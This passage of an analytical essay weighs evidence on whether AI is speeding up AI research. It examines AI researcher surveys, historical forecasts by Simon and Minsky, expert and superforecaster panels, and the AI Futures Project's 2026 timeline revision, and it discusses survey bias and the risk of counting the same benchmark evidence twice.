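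Researchers can get around this limit by keeping useful parts of a failed attempt, starting many agents at once, or trying experiments that would have been too laborious before. Anthropic's newest internal models may also be considerably better than the agents in OpenAI's data. But all of these would have to help a great deal to turn a twofold speed-up into a tenfold one, especially since researchers also spend time on decisions that agents handle badly.

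The available records make an uplift by a factor of two or three more plausible. It fits the code output after allowing for longer code, and it could explain an overall acceleration of about 1.3 or 1.4 times. It can't explain a doubling that comes almost entirely from AI, unless labour matters more relative to experiments than Cotra assumes. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing success rates on its own research tasks, as OpenAI has done, and the time its staff spend checking and correcting the results.

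## What experts report and forecast

Only a few companies have records like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but surveys reach far more people. In some, AI researchers report whether progress in their own areas sped up. In others, researchers and forecasters predict what machines will be able to do and when.

### Whether researchers noticed a speed-up

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked them which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether that area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time there. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers from three of the surveys. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

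| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 60% | 17% |

The original report on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), has slightly different figures of 65% and 11%.

These majorities are less informative than they look, partly because the periods are short. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for five years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of the same paper), and so was comparing two periods of about two and a half years. The question also gave no scale for measuring progress, so respondents who looked at yearly gains could truthfully report faster progress even if the doubling time never changed. This may well have happened, because METR's time horizons doubled at a fairly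 steady rate from 2019 until at least 2023, while most respondents in 2022 and 2023 reported a speed-up.

Memory could push the answers in the same direction. People remember recent results better, and they understand their field better after several years in it.

Selection matters too, because researchers in areas that stall may leave or stop publishing, and then they aren't invited to the survey. But selection alone probably can't explain the result. Suppose equal numbers of researchers began in areas that later sped up and areas that later slowed down. About 72% of those in the slowing areas would have had to drop out to leave 60% reporting a speed-up and 17% a slowdown, which is a high rate for five years. Asking the same question in a field with a steady, well-measured rate of progress would show how much of the rest comes from memory.

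Few respondents seem to have taken part because they had strong views on the subject. Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of them had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. AI Impacts also paid participants to attract people who would otherwise have ignored the invitation.

AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at conferences. The answers also came only three months after the first reasoning model was released, too early to reflect most of the faster progress that followed.

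### Simon, Minsky and their colleagues

Some of the earliest forecasts by AI researchers were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the creators of the Logic Theorist, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2025, 40 years after that deadline, robots still couldn't do most household chores reliably.

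*Life* magazine's 1970 article on Shakey attributed an even bolder forecast to Marvin Minsky of MIT. He reportedly expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. There is some reason to believe him, because the article also exaggerated Shakey's abilities, claiming that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when the real robot needed specially painted boxes. Nothing like the forecast had happened by 1978, when the eight years ended.

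Famous forecasts are a poor sample of opinion because people remember the boldest ones most easily. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites an early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Donald Michie, one of the researchers behind Freddy, reported the results in 1973. Almost all respondents thought human-level machines were at least 20 years away, and many chose 50 years or more. So Simon's optimism wasn't typical, at least by then.

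By 2006 many researchers had become very cautious. At a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI, 41% of those who voted said machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

### Dates that moved both ways

AI Impacts asks one group of respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a separate group when machines will be able to do so for every occupation. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of each.

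| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task has moved earlier in each survey, and the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. But the date for machines being able to do every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, respondents have since given later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. Some of the shift to later dates could be habit, because a person who always says "ten years" will give a later date every time.

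It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 56 years to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues suspect that much of the gap comes from how the questions were worded. Other changes in wording also had large effects. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance for given years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the shift is still informative because AI Impacts used the same wording in both.

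AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range of years rather than a single year. It combines both questions from the 2023 survey and puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

Respondents had seen progress speed up, but their forecasts were longer than even a constant pace would imply. Grace and colleagues also asked how far their area had come towards human level since they joined it. Someone who has seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years can expect the rest to take 20 more at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years, but respondents gave 24 years when asked directly about every task. They may have reasonably expected the slowest areas to delay the overall result.

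### The Forecasting Research Institute panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. It puts some of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

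The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, and outsiders can check that forecast much sooner. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The doubling times below follow from the forecasts for the end of 2026, a little over eight months later.

| Group | 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Year the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
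| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts and superforecasters were in effect predicting a return to METR's original doubling time of seven months. The experts' longer-range forecast is even slower. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in September 2027 at seven months each. The experts' date of 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 18 months.

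The short forecasts already look too low. METR's 50% horizon more than tripled between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. If the 80% horizon grew in proportion, it reached about five hours in September 2026. This is an estimate, because METR changed its tasks in between.

Experts also disagree widely, which a median does not show. In an earlier round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own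 uncertainty. It also notes that most of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict.

Some of the panel's figures are easy to misread. In one case, the experts predicted what share of panel members would later say that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events, and their average answer was 23%. The institute wrongly presented this result as a probability, then corrected the wording of its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, an online announcement of the panel, objected.

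### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had AI taking over AI research during 2027, but the group's members later pushed their forecasts back. By August 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. The group defines this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

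On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates forward again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier, was their main reason. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by

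1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The group uses a speed-up of 1.7, which is five months ahead of its 2025 scenario. Its most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
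| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these dates are within a year of each other, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, including the staff polls. If the total acceleration is only a factor of 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI contributes a factor of 1.24, which would give much less reason to revise anything.

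The last method treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact, but a surprising measurement should also raise doubts about the measurement. Suppose that someone fully trusted the old 4% figure. Suppose also that METR would report such a high number 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that it was real would be

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

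The group had good reason to trust its old model less than that, since nobody had tested it on events like these. But if the model was badly wrong, the few runs that happen to match METR's figure are a doubtful basis for forecasting 2027. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reach strong conclusions about where their model failed and published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

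### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters look at the same benchmarks as everyone else, so forecasts like these are not independent evidence that AI is accelerating. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he says he bases his dates largely on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures group relies on METR's report and on ECI scores. If METR has overestimated how fast these horizons are growing, both forecasts will be wrong. Treating METR's trend and the two forecasts as separate support would count much of the same evidence three times.

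A forecast adds to the public data when the forecaster knows something missing from them, such as unreleased results. People inside AI companies have that knowledge, but they also have a financial interest in what others believe about their products.

A forecaster's past errors are useful mainly for correcting that forecaster's next prediction. Simon's predicted dates were far too early, as were Moravec's for universal robots. But in 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected it to be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and within three years OpenAI reported major mathematical results from one of its models. Researchers as a group have been too optimistic about some abilities and too pessimistic about others, so no single correction suits all of their forecasts.

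Underestimates alone don't show that progress is accelerating. If horizons doubled every four months, a panel that always assumed seven months would underestimate them every year, even though the pace never changed. Better evidence would be a group whose forecasts were about right for years and then began to fall short by growing amounts. None of these groups has made the same short-range forecasts for long enough to provide that evidence.
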